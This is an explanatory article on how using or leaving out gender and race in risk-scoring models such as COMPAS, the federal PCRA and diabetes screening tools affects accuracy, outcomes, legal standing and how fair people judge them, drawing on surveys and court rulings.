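# How the features an AI model uses, including gender and race, affect how fair people think it is

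## What it means for a model to use gender or race, and how perceived fairness is measured

Perceived fairness is how fair people say a model is, or how fair they say it is for the model to use a particular piece of information. A model can meet every mathematical and legal standard and still strike most people as unfair. Courts, employers, lenders and hospitals use statistical models to estimate how likely someone is to reoffend, do well in a job, repay a loan or fall ill. Most people object when such a model uses gender or race, and researchers have run surveys and experiments to test how firm that objection is. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 39 empirical studies of how people judge algorithmic decisions, with over 25,000 observations in total. Eleven of the 39 dealt with criminal justice, most often with the decision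 to jail or release a defendant before trial. The usual example in criminal justice is COMPAS, an American tool.

### From features to a decision

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial product that predicts whether people accused or convicted of crimes will offend again. The company Northpointe, now Equivant, first developed it in 1998. A feature is a piece of information about a person that a model takes as input, such as prior arrests or age. According to the news organisation ProPublica, COMPAS gets its features from 137 questions, which are answered either by the defendant or from criminal records. One of these questions is whether a parent ever went to jail or prison.

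The model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Northpointe's own *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) prints the sum for violent reoffending, though without the values of the weights:

risk score = − w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × vocational and educational problems + w₅ × history of noncompliance

Developers set the weights using data on people whose later conduct they know, giving the largest weights to the features that tracked that conduct most closely. For the pretrial version, those people were 2,831 felony defendants from Kent County, Michigan, according to Stanford Law School's *COMPAS PRRS II Factsheet* (2019).

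The guide gives the example of a 51-year-old man who was first arrested at 33 and has several arrests for assault. His age lowers the sum so much that he scores 3 out of 10 for violence, which is in the low range. If he were 25 and had first been arrested at 16, he would score 8.

Those numbers out of 10 are deciles. The software ranks a person's raw sum against a reference population, the norm group, and reports which tenth the person falls into. Deciles 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. When New York State's criminal justice agency, DCJS, checked the tool on probation cases, rearrest rates rose with the risk level, from 16.9% in the low group to 32.7% in the medium group and 53.8% in the high group. Nearly half of the high-risk group had no new arrest.

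A score becomes a decision when someone sets a threshold. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) write the rule as "detain if s(x) ≥ t", where s(x) is the score of a person with features x and t is the cut-off. Real judges have more discretion than this rule allows. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed judges to consider a COMPAS score at sentencing but not to treat it as decisive. Experiments often leave out this discretion and ask about a model whose output alone determines who is released.

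### Blind models, group-specific models and proxies

A sensitive attribute is a characteristic, such as gender or race, on which the law widely prohibits discrimination. A blind model does not receive the sensitive attribute as input. A group-specific model, which some papers call "tailored", receives it and can score groups differently.

COMPAS does not include race among its questions, so it is blind to race, but it does use gender. A Wisconsin judge considered a COMPAS report when sentencing Eric Loomis, who argued that the use of his gender violated his right to due process. Northpointe keeps the software's weights secret, so the two sides could not agree on what it did. Loomis contended that it treated being male as a risk factor. The State answered that men and women get the same assessment and that the software then compares each offender with others of the same gender. Northpointe's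 guide fits the State's account, since the default norm group is specific to gender.

A tool that predicts reoffending can use gender in two very different ways. It can rank women only against other women, which gives a woman a higher decile than a man with the same raw sum if women's raw sums are generally lower. It can also include gender in the prediction itself, which would normally lower a woman's score because women reoffend less often. A survey question about whether a tool should "take gender into account" covers both uses, but respondents probably have the second in mind.

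A blind model, which leaves out a sensitive attribute such as gender or race, can still produce unequal results through proxies, features that are not themselves sensitive but carry information about the attribute. Caton and Haas (2020), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, list postcode and felony records as possible proxies for race, and occupation, income and working hours for gender. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that scores applicants by neighbourhood and ignores their income and credit history. The bank never asks about race, but it can still refuse creditworthy minority applicants because of where they live. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), a survey of the field, calls blindness "fairness through unawareness" and adds that an unrepresentative sample can also bias a blind model.

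*Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (2022), a study of US lending law, discusses removing the proxies as well, and the difficulty of deciding what counts as one. Many useful features differ somewhat between groups. Under one test that the study cites, a feature counts as a proxy only if it still correlates with race after the lender accounts for the applicant's underlying credit risk. But a lender can apply this test only roughly, because nobody observes underlying credit risk directly, and the model is built to estimate it.

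### Four ways to compare two groups

Participants in these experiments often read about accuracy, errors or release rates. The table illustrates these terms with real counts from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which followed defendants in Broward County, Florida, for two years. ProPublica counted a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending and a new arrest as reoffending.

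| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rated low, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Rated medium or high, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Rated low, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Rated medium or high, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Total | 3,696 | 2,454 |

The **base rate** is how often the predicted outcome occurs in a group. Here it is 51% for Black defendants (1,901 of 3,696) and 39% for white defendants (966 of 2,454).

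**Accuracy** is the share of all predictions that turned out right, whether the prediction was a new arrest or none. It is similar for the two groups, at 64% and 67%.

The **false positive rate** is the share of people the model wrongly flagged, among those who would not have had the predicted bad outcome. It is 45% for Black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23% for white defendants (349 of 1,488). ProPublica took this gap as evidence of racial bias, which Northpointe disputed.

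**Equal outcomes** means that the same share of each group gets the favourable result. COMPAS did not use race as a feature, yet it gave the favourable result, a low-risk rating, to 41% of Black defendants and 65% of white defendants.

These measures can conflict even when a model makes no mistakes. Such a model would have flagged 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants. Its accuracy would be perfect and its false positive rate zero in both groups, but its outcomes would still be unequal. Equalising the outcomes would require misclassifying some defendants.

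The counts are more useful for learning the arithmetic than for measuring crime in Broward County. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an error in how ProPublica assembled its two-year files, and a new arrest is an imperfect sign of a new crime.

### Two views of discrimination

American constitutional lawyers have two reasons for objecting to a model that uses race, both of which grew out of a long argument over the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. *The Strange Career of Antisubordination* (Driver, 2024) describes both. On the anticlassification view, the government may not sort people by race at all. The antisubordination view, whose founding statement the legal scholar Owen Fiss wrote in 1976, allows such sorting as long as it does not keep a disadvantaged group in its inferior position.

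Both views support *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling against segregated schools, because segregation assigned children to schools by race and also marked Black children as inferior.

Anticlassification and antisubordination can conflict over university admissions. *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning*, by Nyarko, Goel and Sommers, gives the example of a public university that automatically awards 20 points out of 100 to applicants from underrepresented minorities. Anticlassification forbids the bonus whatever its purpose, while antisubordination can allow it because it helps a group that society has held back. The algorithmic counterpart is an affirmative algorithm, a model that deliberately favours members of historically marginalised groups over otherwise similar people.

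People can also disagree about a rule that doesn't mention race. In the 1950s, for example, the Duke Power Company began to require a high-school diploma for promotion, which shut out many Black employees. Someone who objects only to classifying people by race would have little reason to object to this rule. The US Supreme Court held it illegal in 1971 because it had little to do with doing the job well. The Court based its decision on employment law, which restricts rules like this more than the Constitution does.

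In constitutional law, courts currently favor anticlassification. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against Harvard's race-conscious admissions, writing that "eliminating racial discrimination means eliminating all of it." Courts examine the use of gender less strictly than the use of race. In *Loomis* the Supreme Court of Wisconsin accepted the use of gender because it made the scores more accurate, but the court did not rule on equal protection because Loomis had not brought that claim. *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020) warns of a considerable risk that courts would strike down a model that uses race, either openly or through a proxy.

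Members of the public rarely speak of equal protection, but their reasons divide along similar lines. A process-based reason, which corresponds to anticlassification, is an objection to how a decision is made, for example that classifying people by race is wrong in itself. An outcome-based reason, which corresponds to antisubordination, is an objection to what a decision leads to, for example that more Black defendants would go to jail. Someone could want a blind model for either of these reasons, so the answer "leave race out" doesn't show which one a respondent has. To separate the two, a researcher has to describe a case in which leaving race out hurts Black defendants. Someone with a process-based reason should still want the blind model in that case, while someone worried about jail numbers should now prefer the model that uses race.

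The match is less close than it seems, though, because opponents of affirmative action have also used antisubordination arguments, which is Driver's main point. Justice William O. Douglas wrote in 1974 that racial preferences marked the students they were meant to help as inferior, and Justice Clarence Thomas has since made a similar argument. A respondent who cares a great deal about the standing of Black Americans might therefore oppose a race-conscious tool even if it led to fewer of them being jailed.

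### How researchers measure perceived fairness

In nearly all of the quantitative studies, participants read about an algorithm or its results and then say how fair it is. The description they read is called a vignette, a short, realistic scenario that the researcher controls. Researchers deliberately keep vignettes plain. For example, *The New Social Image* (2026), an experiment on AI assistants in office meetings, had its filmed characters discuss matters like holiday plans so that viewers would focus on the AI rather than the business of the meeting.

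When a study describes a model simply, participants fill in the missing details themselves. Nyarko and colleagues told some participants how many defendants each tool would release but not how it would affect public safety, reasoning that a fuller account would overload them. These participants' answers must therefore rest partly on what they already believed about crime.

The question that follows the vignette usually takes one of two forms. One is a rating scale, on which participants give each model a number. *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (2026) had people rate three versions of a medical AI from 1 to 7. Ratings show how strongly participants feel and let them approve of every model or none. But ratings are hard to compare across studies, because the difference between an average of 4.2 in one paper and 4.8 in another may reflect only how the questions were worded.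 Starke and colleagues found that seven studies relied on a single question such as "How fair was this?", that sixteen adapted existing fairness scales, and that nobody had validated a scale for algorithms.

A forced choice makes participants pick between two models. Nyarko and colleagues let participants state a strong or slight preference for either the blind tool or the group-specific one, with an "other" option but no neutral midpoint. This format shows which option people prefer when both have drawbacks, but not whether they find either acceptable. Harrison, Hanson and colleagues (2020) addressed this in *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning* by asking for ratings as well as a comparison, then asking whether participants would prefer a human judge to either model. They also described defendants as "mistakenly denied bail" instead of using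 the phrase "false positive".

A survey that asks everyone the same questions can show what people think and how groups, such as conservatives and liberals, differ. It is less able to show what would change people's minds, so researchers test that with random assignment. Nyarko and colleagues randomly assigned participants to read about either race or gender, and randomly chose which of them would first read an argument against blinding. With enough participants, the groups should be alike on average in everything else, so if those who read the argument answer differently, that is good evidence that the argument caused the difference. The experiment measures the effect of that particular text, read once, a few minutes before the question.

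The alternative is to show every participant every version, as *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) does in a survey in Bangladesh that covers five everyday uses, from ride-sharing to beauty filters. This takes fewer participants because each person's answers can be compared with one another. But an early question can affect the answer to a later one, and participants who see every version may guess what the researcher is testing. Shuffling the questions spreads the effects of order evenly across the versions, but it doesn't prevent participants from guessing the purpose of the study.

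Participants mostly come from online panels, whose members answer surveys for small payments. Harrison and colleagues paid 502 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk $2.50 each for a survey that took a median of 14 minutes, and they do not claim the sample is representative. Nyarko and colleagues recruited 1,009 Americans through another panel, Prolific, and matched the sample to the US population on sex, age and ethnicity. Matching makes a sample more representative, but it can still differ from the population in schooling or familiarity with computers. Most of the evidence also comes from the United States, where at least 23 of the 39 studies in Starke and colleagues' review took place.

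Survey respondents may not mean what they say. Many know which answer about race sounds decent, and a survey gives them no reason to risk a different one. Some researchers pay respondents to encourage candour. *Effort-aware Fairness* (2025) used Bayesian Truth Serum, which scores an answer more highly when it proves more common than respondents had predicted, and promised $5 to the top tenth of scorers. It is hard to know whether this overcomes embarrassment about race.

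The scenarios are also hypothetical, in that participants may think the data are invented and the decision is about a stranger. Nyarko and colleagues tested whether the first matters by showing participants real data from Broward County and telling only half of them that the study was real. On a scale from −3 (strongly prefer the blind tool) to 3, the averages were −1 and −0.86, a difference that could be due to chance. So believing the data are invented seems to matter little, though it may matter much more that the defendant is a stranger. *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020) made the decision personal by telling online workers that an algorithm had passed or failed them for a coveted qualification on their own platform. Starke and colleagues cite two studies in which people judged an algorithm fairer when it had decided in their favour. Someone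 who has never faced a bail hearing judges the tool without this kind of self-interest.

Few studies ask what people would do about an algorithm they thought unfair. One study that Starke and colleagues review asked students whether they would protest against or leave a university that used an algorithm for admissions, so it measured intentions rather than actions.

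## How leaving out gender or race can hurt the people it is meant to protect

A model that leaves out gender and race gives the same score to any two people whose other features match. If one group reoffends less often than another with the same record, that score is too high for the first group and too low for the second. Some people can then be detained, or miss a medical test, because the model ignored their gender or race. Whether this happens depends on the score threshold used to make the decision.

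### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women have identical records, and 300 of the men and 200 of the women would reoffend if released. A model that leaves out gender gives everyone the same score, the average of 25%. A model that uses gender scores the men at 30% and the women at 20%. The model without gender is not calibrated for either group. Calibration for a group means that, for example, about 20% of the members scored at 20% go on to have the predicted outcome.

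Suppose the court detains everyone who scores at or above a threshold.

| Threshold | Model | Men detained | Women detained | Detained, would not have reoffended | Released, reoffended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | Blind | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 0 |
| 22% | Group-specific | 1,000 | 0 | 700 | 200 |
| 28% | Blind | 0 | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| 28% | Group-specific | 1,000 | 0 | 700 | 200 |

If the threshold for detention is a 22% risk, leaving out gender puts 1,000 women in jail, 800 of whom would not have reoffended. It also prevents 200 offences, but a court that sets its threshold at 22% has already decided that a 20% risk doesn't justify detention. If the threshold is 28%, leaving out gender keeps 1,000 men out of jail and makes no difference to the women, who are released either way.

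So leaving out gender hurts the women only if the threshold is above 20% and no higher than 25%. It helps the men if the threshold is above 25% and no higher than 30%. At any other threshold, the two models lead to the same decisions. Adding gender never makes the women worse off, because it can only lower their scores. Including group membership benefits whichever group reoffends less among people with the same record, which may not be the group that society has held back.

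The blind score also depends on who else is in the data, and it is least accurate for a small group whose risk differs from everyone else's. If the data covered 1,500 men and 500 women, with the same reoffending rates as before, the average would be 27.5%, and the model would overestimate each woman's risk by 7.5 points instead of 5.

### Gender and reoffending

Women reoffend less than men with similar records, at least as measured by new arrests. Jennifer Skeem, John Monahan and Christopher Lowenkamp tested this in a 2016 study of 14,310 federal offenders, summarised in Palo Alto University's *Gender Equality is an Inequality in Risk Assessment*. They examined the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), which leaves out gender. Federal probation officers complete it when someone begins a term of supervision.

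The researchers had expected to find little gender bias. The PCRA predicted arrests well for both sexes, but it overestimated women's risk. Among people with 10 to 12 points, the moderate-risk range, the chance of reoffending was 52% for men and 37% for women. At the same score, men were 1.53 times more likely to have a new arrest for any crime and 2.27 times more likely to have one for a violent crime.

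Federal officers use the PCRA to decide how much supervision and help people get, so it did not lengthen the prison sentences of the women in this study. But women could get longer sentences from courts that use similar tools for sentencing. Skeem and colleagues propose keeping the same questions but interpreting the total score differently for women, so that a woman with 11 points counts as a 37% risk. Unlike COMPAS's default ranking of women against other women, this would lower a woman's estimated risk.

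Adding gender to the questions might not solve the problem by itself, because a tool can include a feature but give it too little weight. The PCRA includes age, but it still overestimated rearrests among offenders over 40 and underestimated them among those aged 25 and under, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Federal Post Conviction Risk Assessment Research Compendium* (2018). Skeem and colleagues could not say whether tools that include gender overestimate women's risk any less.

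The study covers one tool and one population, but the problem does not seem limited to them. *Comparing meters to yards*, which uses data on 241,596 young people in ten states, describes girls and women as "frequently overclassified" by tools presented as gender-neutral. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) likewise reports that gender-blind tools in criminal justice tend to overestimate women's risk and underestimate men's. In criminal justice, this is the best-supported of the claims that blinding can backfire.

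### Race and diabetes screening

For race, the clearest figures come from medicine, where researchers can check a prediction against a blood test. No comparable check exists for predictions of crime. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues used a national health survey of about 18,000 American adults to estimate each person's risk of diabetes. They used a threshold of 1.5%, above which a patient can expect screening to do more good than harm.

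The race-blind model used only age and body mass index (BMI), a measure of weight relative to height. It underestimated diabetes risk for Asian, Black and Hispanic patients and overestimated it for white patients. For example, a 30-year-old Asian patient with a BMI of 21.5 was given a 1.15% risk and not recommended for screening, although the actual diabetes rate among Asian patients with that score was close to 2%. A 40-year-old white patient with a BMI of 20.5 was given a 1.9% risk and recommended for screening, although only 1.3% of similar patients had diabetes. The model failed to recommend screening for nearly 14% of Asian patients who could expect to benefit from it. It also recommended that about 9% of white patients get a screening that could be expected to leave them worse off.

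Those percentages are shares of all Asian and all white patients in the analysis, not just those with diabetes. Most of the Asian patients the blind model did not select were healthy, and the harm to them was missing a precaution.

*Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2023), by the same group of researchers, estimates the size of that harm. It sets the cost of a screening at 1 unit and the value of detecting diabetes at 70 units. Screening a person whose risk is p is therefore worth 70p − 1, which is zero at a risk of about 1.4%. Screening the Asian patient with a 2% risk is worth 0.4 units, or $40 if a screening costs $100. Screening the white patient with a 1.3% risk loses about $9.

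Averaged over everyone in a group, the gain from including race was about $7.77 per Asian person and $1.60 per white person. It was close to zero for Black and Hispanic people, even though the model without race underestimated their risk too. Most people's risk is far enough from the screening threshold that a better estimate does not change the decision. The two models led to the same decision for about 84% of Asian, 93% of white, 96% of Hispanic and 97% of Black people. The rest were close to the threshold, where screening makes little net difference.

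Coots and colleagues added other features to a race-blind model, including gender, waist size, family history of diabetes, income and health insurance. Its estimates still had errors that differed by race.

*A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2025) later extended the analysis to heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer. For each disease, at least 95% of people would get the same decision whether or not the model used race. The study assumed that the race-aware models were accurate and measured the race-blind ones against them, so its estimate of how much the choice matters depends on that assumption.

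Both papers make an exception for rationing. If only the riskiest quarter of patients could have statins, a drug for preventing heart disease, the risk threshold for treatment would rise to about 12%. Many people below it would still benefit from treatment, so mistakes about whom to leave out would do more harm. With this limit, Coots and colleagues found that using race produced a much larger gain for Black patients, whose heart risk the race-blind model underestimated.

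The reassuring part of this result doesn't carry over to bail. A patient near the screening threshold experiences both the burdens and the benefits of the test, so a wrong decision does that patient little harm. When a defendant is near the detention threshold, nearly all the harm of detention falls on the defendant, while other people get the benefit. The court may be almost indifferent between jailing and releasing a woman with a 20% risk, but the decision matters a lot to her.

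Medicine has meanwhile moved towards models that leave out race. Hospitals have largely replaced a kidney-function equation that used race, and the American Heart Association has released heart-risk equations without it. Undark's *Medicine’s Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026), an opinion piece by a doctor of internal medicine, welcomes new heart-disease guidelines that take the same approach, and recalls the awkwardness of a calculator with the question "Black, White, or other?" Critics of race-based equations also fear that they encourage a belief in innate biological differences or reduce patients' trust in their doctors. If the clinical gain from including race is only a few dollars per person, those concerns could reasonably outweigh it. The answer may differ by disease, though. Madhusoodanan's *New study suggests that sometimes, a race-based algorithm could improve health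 equity* reports on colorectal cancer research in which including race could reduce disparities under certain conditions.

### When an arrest means less for one group

Blinding a model to race can hurt Black defendants when police arrest Black people more readily than white people. Mayson (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out*, draws on experience as a public defender in New Orleans, where police arrested Black men "all the time for trivial things" and hardly ever arrested white men. Three past arrests were therefore weak evidence that a Black man was dangerous and strong evidence that a white man was. A race-blind model has to give three arrests the same weight for both, so it overstates the Black man's risk relative to the white man's. A model that received race could give arrests less weight for Black defendants, which would lower their average score and make the model more accurate.

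Mayson writes that race "might" change what an arrest predicts, and the New Orleans case is only an illustration. But Richard Berk and Marie VanNostrand, who build such tools, each reported from their own data that past misdemeanour convictions were less predictive of serious arrests for people of colour than for white people. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission dropped past arrests from its tool because their predictive value differed so much by race, although this made the tool less accurate.

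The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts reports, however, that in a sample of 34,794 Black and white offenders, a given score on the federal PCRA meant essentially the same probability of rearrest for both groups. On this evidence, leaving out race did not lead the tool to overestimate Black offenders' risk, whereas leaving out gender led it to overestimate women's.

But testing a model against rearrests cannot settle the question, because the same police forces make both the past arrests and the future ones. Suppose two men have three arrests each. Where the first man lives, police make an arrest for one offence in two, and where the second lives, for one in ten. The first has committed about 6 offences and the second about 30. If neither the men nor the police change, each man will have three more arrests over a similar period. Judged by rearrests, the two men are equally risky, even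 though the second commits five times as many crimes. Adding where they live (or their race) to the model would not improve its predictions of rearrests.

An extra feature can even make the predictions worse. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, simulated people whose arrests depended on their behaviour and on how heavily police patrolled their neighbourhood. They trained one model on past arrests alone and another on past arrests and neighbourhood. The second model was always better at predicting new arrests, but it was worse at predicting crime when neighbourhood had little to do with behaviour. If two people have the same arrest record, the one in the more heavily policed area is more likely to be arrested but has probably committed fewer offences.

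From this they derive a rule for linear models. A developer should leave a feature out if, among people with the same values on the other features, it correlates positively with the recorded outcome and negatively with the true outcome, or the reverse. The example concerns neighbourhood, but the rule applies to any feature, including race. The developer can calculate only the first correlation, because the second requires knowing who has actually committed crimes.

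Letting a model use race therefore corrects for unequal policing only if the outcome it predicts is less distorted than the arrests it uses as input. Mayson thinks models should predict something closer to serious harm instead of arrest for any offence, but concedes that arrests for violent crime may also be skewed. Many participants became more willing to use race when Nyarko and colleagues told them that leaving it out could harm Black defendants, which is possible but not established in American courts.

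### When using race raises a group's scores

Suppose the worked example were about race, with 1,000 Black and 1,000 white defendants whose records are identical. If 300 of the Black defendants and 200 of the white defendants are arrested again, adding race to the model raises every Black defendant's score from 25% to 30%. At a threshold of 28%, the court then detains all the Black defendants and none of the white ones. The blind model protects the disadvantaged group in this example because it gives everyone a score of 25%, so the court detains no one.

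Many American datasets could produce this result. Mayson calculates that in 2017 the Black arrest rate was at least twice the white rate for every category of crime except drink-driving, liquor-law violations and drunkenness. For murder and robbery it was about seven times as high. But these figures compare whole populations, while the effect on a score depends on how people with the same record compare. For the same reason, the difference in base rates in Broward County doesn't show whether the result occurs there.

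Any gap that remains among people with the same record has two possible explanations. One is that police arrest Black people more often for the same conduct. Marijuana is the standard example, since Black and white Americans use it at about the same rate but police arrest Black users far more often. The other is that the groups commit a particular crime at different rates, which Mayson attributes to segregation and poverty, not innate differences. For violent crime, Skeem and Lowenkamp favour the second explanation, and Mayson takes no position.

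Whether the model should use race depends on what explains the gap. If the gap comes from policing, adding race builds police bias into the score. If it comes from differences in offending, a model that leaves out race underestimates some Black defendants' risk and fails to predict more of their crimes. Since most crime occurs within racial groups, many of the victims will be Black. A judge might still refuse to jail someone for longer because of race, but more people would then become victims of crime.

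Biased records can also lead a model to underestimate a disadvantaged group's risk. When Chohlas-Wood and colleagues retrained their diabetes model to predict doctors' diagnoses alone, rather than diagnoses and blood test results, it underestimated risk for everyone, and most of all for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. This model did use race. One likely reason for the error is that people who see a doctor less often are less likely to be diagnosed, so the model underestimated risk for people with poor access to care.

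A model can also use race to remove its influence. In *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, Yang and Dobbie studied pretrial decisions in New York City and found that nearly all commonly used algorithms disadvantage Black defendants through proxies, even though they exclude race. They designed two models that remove both the direct effect of race and its effect through the other features. Both substantially reduced the number of Black defendants detained compared with the usual algorithms. The group-specific model in the worked example, by contrast, keeps any difference it finds between the groups in the data.

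### What happens when developers drop the attribute

*An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani, 2021) tested blinding and other methods on four practical problems. In each, an organisation could help or inspect only a limited number of cases and wanted to choose those at highest risk. The researchers measured fairness by comparing the share of cases needing attention that the model found in each group. Without correction, the gaps between groups ranged from 30% to 100%.

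| Problem | Attribute removed | Effect on fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach to people at risk of returning to jail, Kansas | Race | Slightly worse |
| Housing safety inspections, San Jose | Median income | None |
| Support for pupils at risk of dropping out, El Salvador | Age relative to school grade | Somewhat better, with some loss of accuracy |
| Help for school projects at risk of missing their funding goal, United States | Poverty level | Somewhat better |

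Removing the attribute never fully closed the gap. Only one of the four cases involved race and none involved gender, so the study is better evidence that removing attributes is unreliable than that it usually harms minorities. All four models were also used to allocate help or attention, where the main danger is being overlooked, whereas in a bail model the danger is a high score.

Setting a separate threshold for each group did work consistently. In the Kansas case, the programme would decide in advance how many places to give Black people and how many to give white people, then take the highest scorers from each group. Lamba and colleagues found that separate thresholds removed the gaps with no appreciable loss of accuracy. But the organisation has to know each person's group and act on it, which American law restricts most when the group is defined by race.

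### What American law allows

Under the US Constitution, a government that classifies people by race must show that the policy is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, a test called strict scrutiny. For gender, courts apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires the policy to be substantially related to an important interest.

*State v. Loomis* (2016) is the main ruling on gender in a risk tool. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin accepted COMPAS's use of gender and found that Loomis had not shown that gender affected his sentence. Nyarko and colleagues note that the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The ruling suggests that using gender is not automatically illegal, but it does not settle whether doing so violates equal protection, and it does not bind courts in other states.

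The legal outlook is worse for using race. The US Supreme Court's 2023 decision against Harvard, which did not concern algorithms, applied strict scrutiny and ended race-conscious admissions at public and private universities. *Race-Aware Algorithms* argues that taking account of race to reduce a model's bias does not always count as discrimination under the law, so some methods would need no special justification. That argument would be hard to make for a bail tool that scored Black and white defendants by different formulas, because it would classify individuals by race.

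More recent legal changes mostly affect what happens when a model that leaves out gender or race still produces unequal results. The 1971 Duke Power ruling allowed employees to challenge a neutral rule that excluded Black workers without good reason, an approach lawyers call disparate impact. *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World* (Banks, Charles and colleagues, 2026) describes how the federal government has turned against this approach. An executive order of April 2025 told agencies to stop using disparate impact as far as possible. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal funds. In June 2026 the department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that federal guidance on disparate impact in employment is unconstitutional and that the main law against discrimination in lending does not cover disparate impact.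 The office's opinions guide the executive branch but do not bind the courts.

The Supreme Court moved in the same direction in *Louisiana v. Callais* (April 2026), which narrowed when the Voting Rights Act calls for drawing electoral districts with race in mind and emphasized present-day intentional discrimination. Banks and colleagues fear that this reasoning will be applied to developers who try to make blind models fairer. A lender's model may never receive race but still reject far more Black applicants because of proxies such as shopping habits. If the lender then chooses a different blind model because its racial gap is smaller, the lender has taken race into account, and that choice could be open to challenge.

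## Which facts about a defendant people think a bail model may use

Nearly everyone in these surveys thinks a bail model may use a defendant's criminal record, and few think it may use race. People disagree about other facts, such as age, drug use and whether a defendant's friends have been arrested. Nina Grgić-Hlača of the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems led the main surveys, in which people judged one fact at a time.

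### One question asked three ways

In *The Case for Process Fairness in Learning*, Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues (2016) asked 100 American workers on Mechanical Turk whether it was fair to use each of nine features from the Broward County data to estimate an offender's risk of reoffending. They also asked whether it would be fair if the feature made the estimate more accurate, and if it made Black people more likely than white people to be rated high-risk. The table gives the share who answered "fair".

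| Feature | No supposition | If Black people get higher ratings | If more accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of prior offences | 95% | 83% | 93% |
| Description of current charge | 86% | 71% | 92% |
| Degree of current charge | 85% | 69% | 91% |
| Juvenile felonies | 74% | 61% | 80% |
| Juvenile misdemeanours | 65% | 53% | 71% |
| Other juvenile offences | 63% | 52% | 69% |
| Age | 44% | 32% | 61% |
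| Gender | 26% | 24% | 55% |
| Race | 21% | 17% | 42% |

If it made the model more accurate, the share of people who accepted using race doubled from 21% to 42%, and the share who accepted gender rose from 26% to 55%. Most people would then allow gender, by a small majority, but still not race. The 17% for race comes from the question about disparity. With 100 participants, any of these percentages could be off by up to about ten points, so the five-point gap between race and gender in the first column may be due to chance, but the increases are too large for that.

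These results may still partly reflect the study's design. The same people answered all 27 questions, and the questionnaire on the website of the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems puts the questions about accuracy last, right after those about Black people's ratings. Participants could easily have guessed that the researchers expected their answers to change. They also were not told how much more accurate the estimates would be, so those who accepted the use of race may have imagined a large improvement.

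For every feature, including gender, the disparity question was about what people would think if using that feature raised Black people's ratings. The 24% in the gender row therefore measures reactions to an odd hypothetical, in which using gender raises Black people's ratings. Nobody was asked what they would think if using gender lowered women's ratings, or if leaving out race raised Black people's.

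*Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues, 2018) reports a larger version of the study, in which 200 workers judged each feature, and found the same pattern. The researchers discarded answers from the under 5% of people who moved in an unexpected direction, for example by calling a feature fair until they heard that it improved accuracy. Discarding these answers would slightly exaggerate the average shift. The researchers also asked about 30 facts that New York police recorded when stopping people, which a model could use to predict whether someone was carrying an illegal weapon. Suspicion of a violent crime was among the most acceptable facts, and race was again near the bottom.

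### Turning the votes into a model

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues wanted developers to be able to use these votes when choosing a model's features. They defined the process fairness of a model as the share of people who accept everything it uses:

process fairness = people who call every feature in the model fair ÷ people asked

A person rejects a model if they find any of its features unacceptable, so a model cannot score higher than its least popular feature. In the 2016 survey, a model that used only prior offences scored 0.95, while any model that used race scored at most 0.21.

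A second version of the measure takes accuracy into account. If a feature improves accuracy in the actual data, this version counts the votes people gave when asked to assume that it does, which raises the ceiling for race to 0.42. The 2018 paper checks for improvement by comparing a model that has only that feature with a model that has none. This test is weak because race could pass it merely by correlating with prior offences, and then add nothing to a model that already has them.

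The developer next decides how many objectors to tolerate and looks for the most accurate model within that limit:

maximise accuracy(S), subject to 1 − process fairness(S) ≤ t

Let t be the largest acceptable share of people who object to at least one feature the model uses. At t = 0 the model can't use any features, so it makes the same prediction for everyone. As t rises, the method first adds prior offences, then the current charge and juvenile felonies, which improve accuracy only a little. At t = 0.55 it drops the charge and juvenile felonies and uses just prior offences and age. Age is far more informative than the features it replaces, but so many people object to it that adding those features back would push the share of objectors above t.

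A computer can try all 512 combinations of nine features. The 30 features in the New York data allow more than a billion combinations, so Grgić-Hlača and colleagues used a faster approximate search. It relies on diminishing returns, which mathematicians call submodularity. Each extra feature leads fewer new people to object, because many of those who dislike it have already rejected the model, and it usually adds less accuracy too. Where the researchers could also test every combination, the search came close to the best answer.

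Following the votes lowers accuracy somewhat. In the 2016 analysis, a model with no features was right 55.6% of the time and a model with only prior offences 63.0%. The best model without age, gender or race reached 64.5%. The best of all 512 models reached 68.1%, which means 36 fewer wrong predictions per 1,000 defendants. It used age, gender, race, prior offences and two kinds of juvenile offence, and only 12% of participants accepted all of these features.

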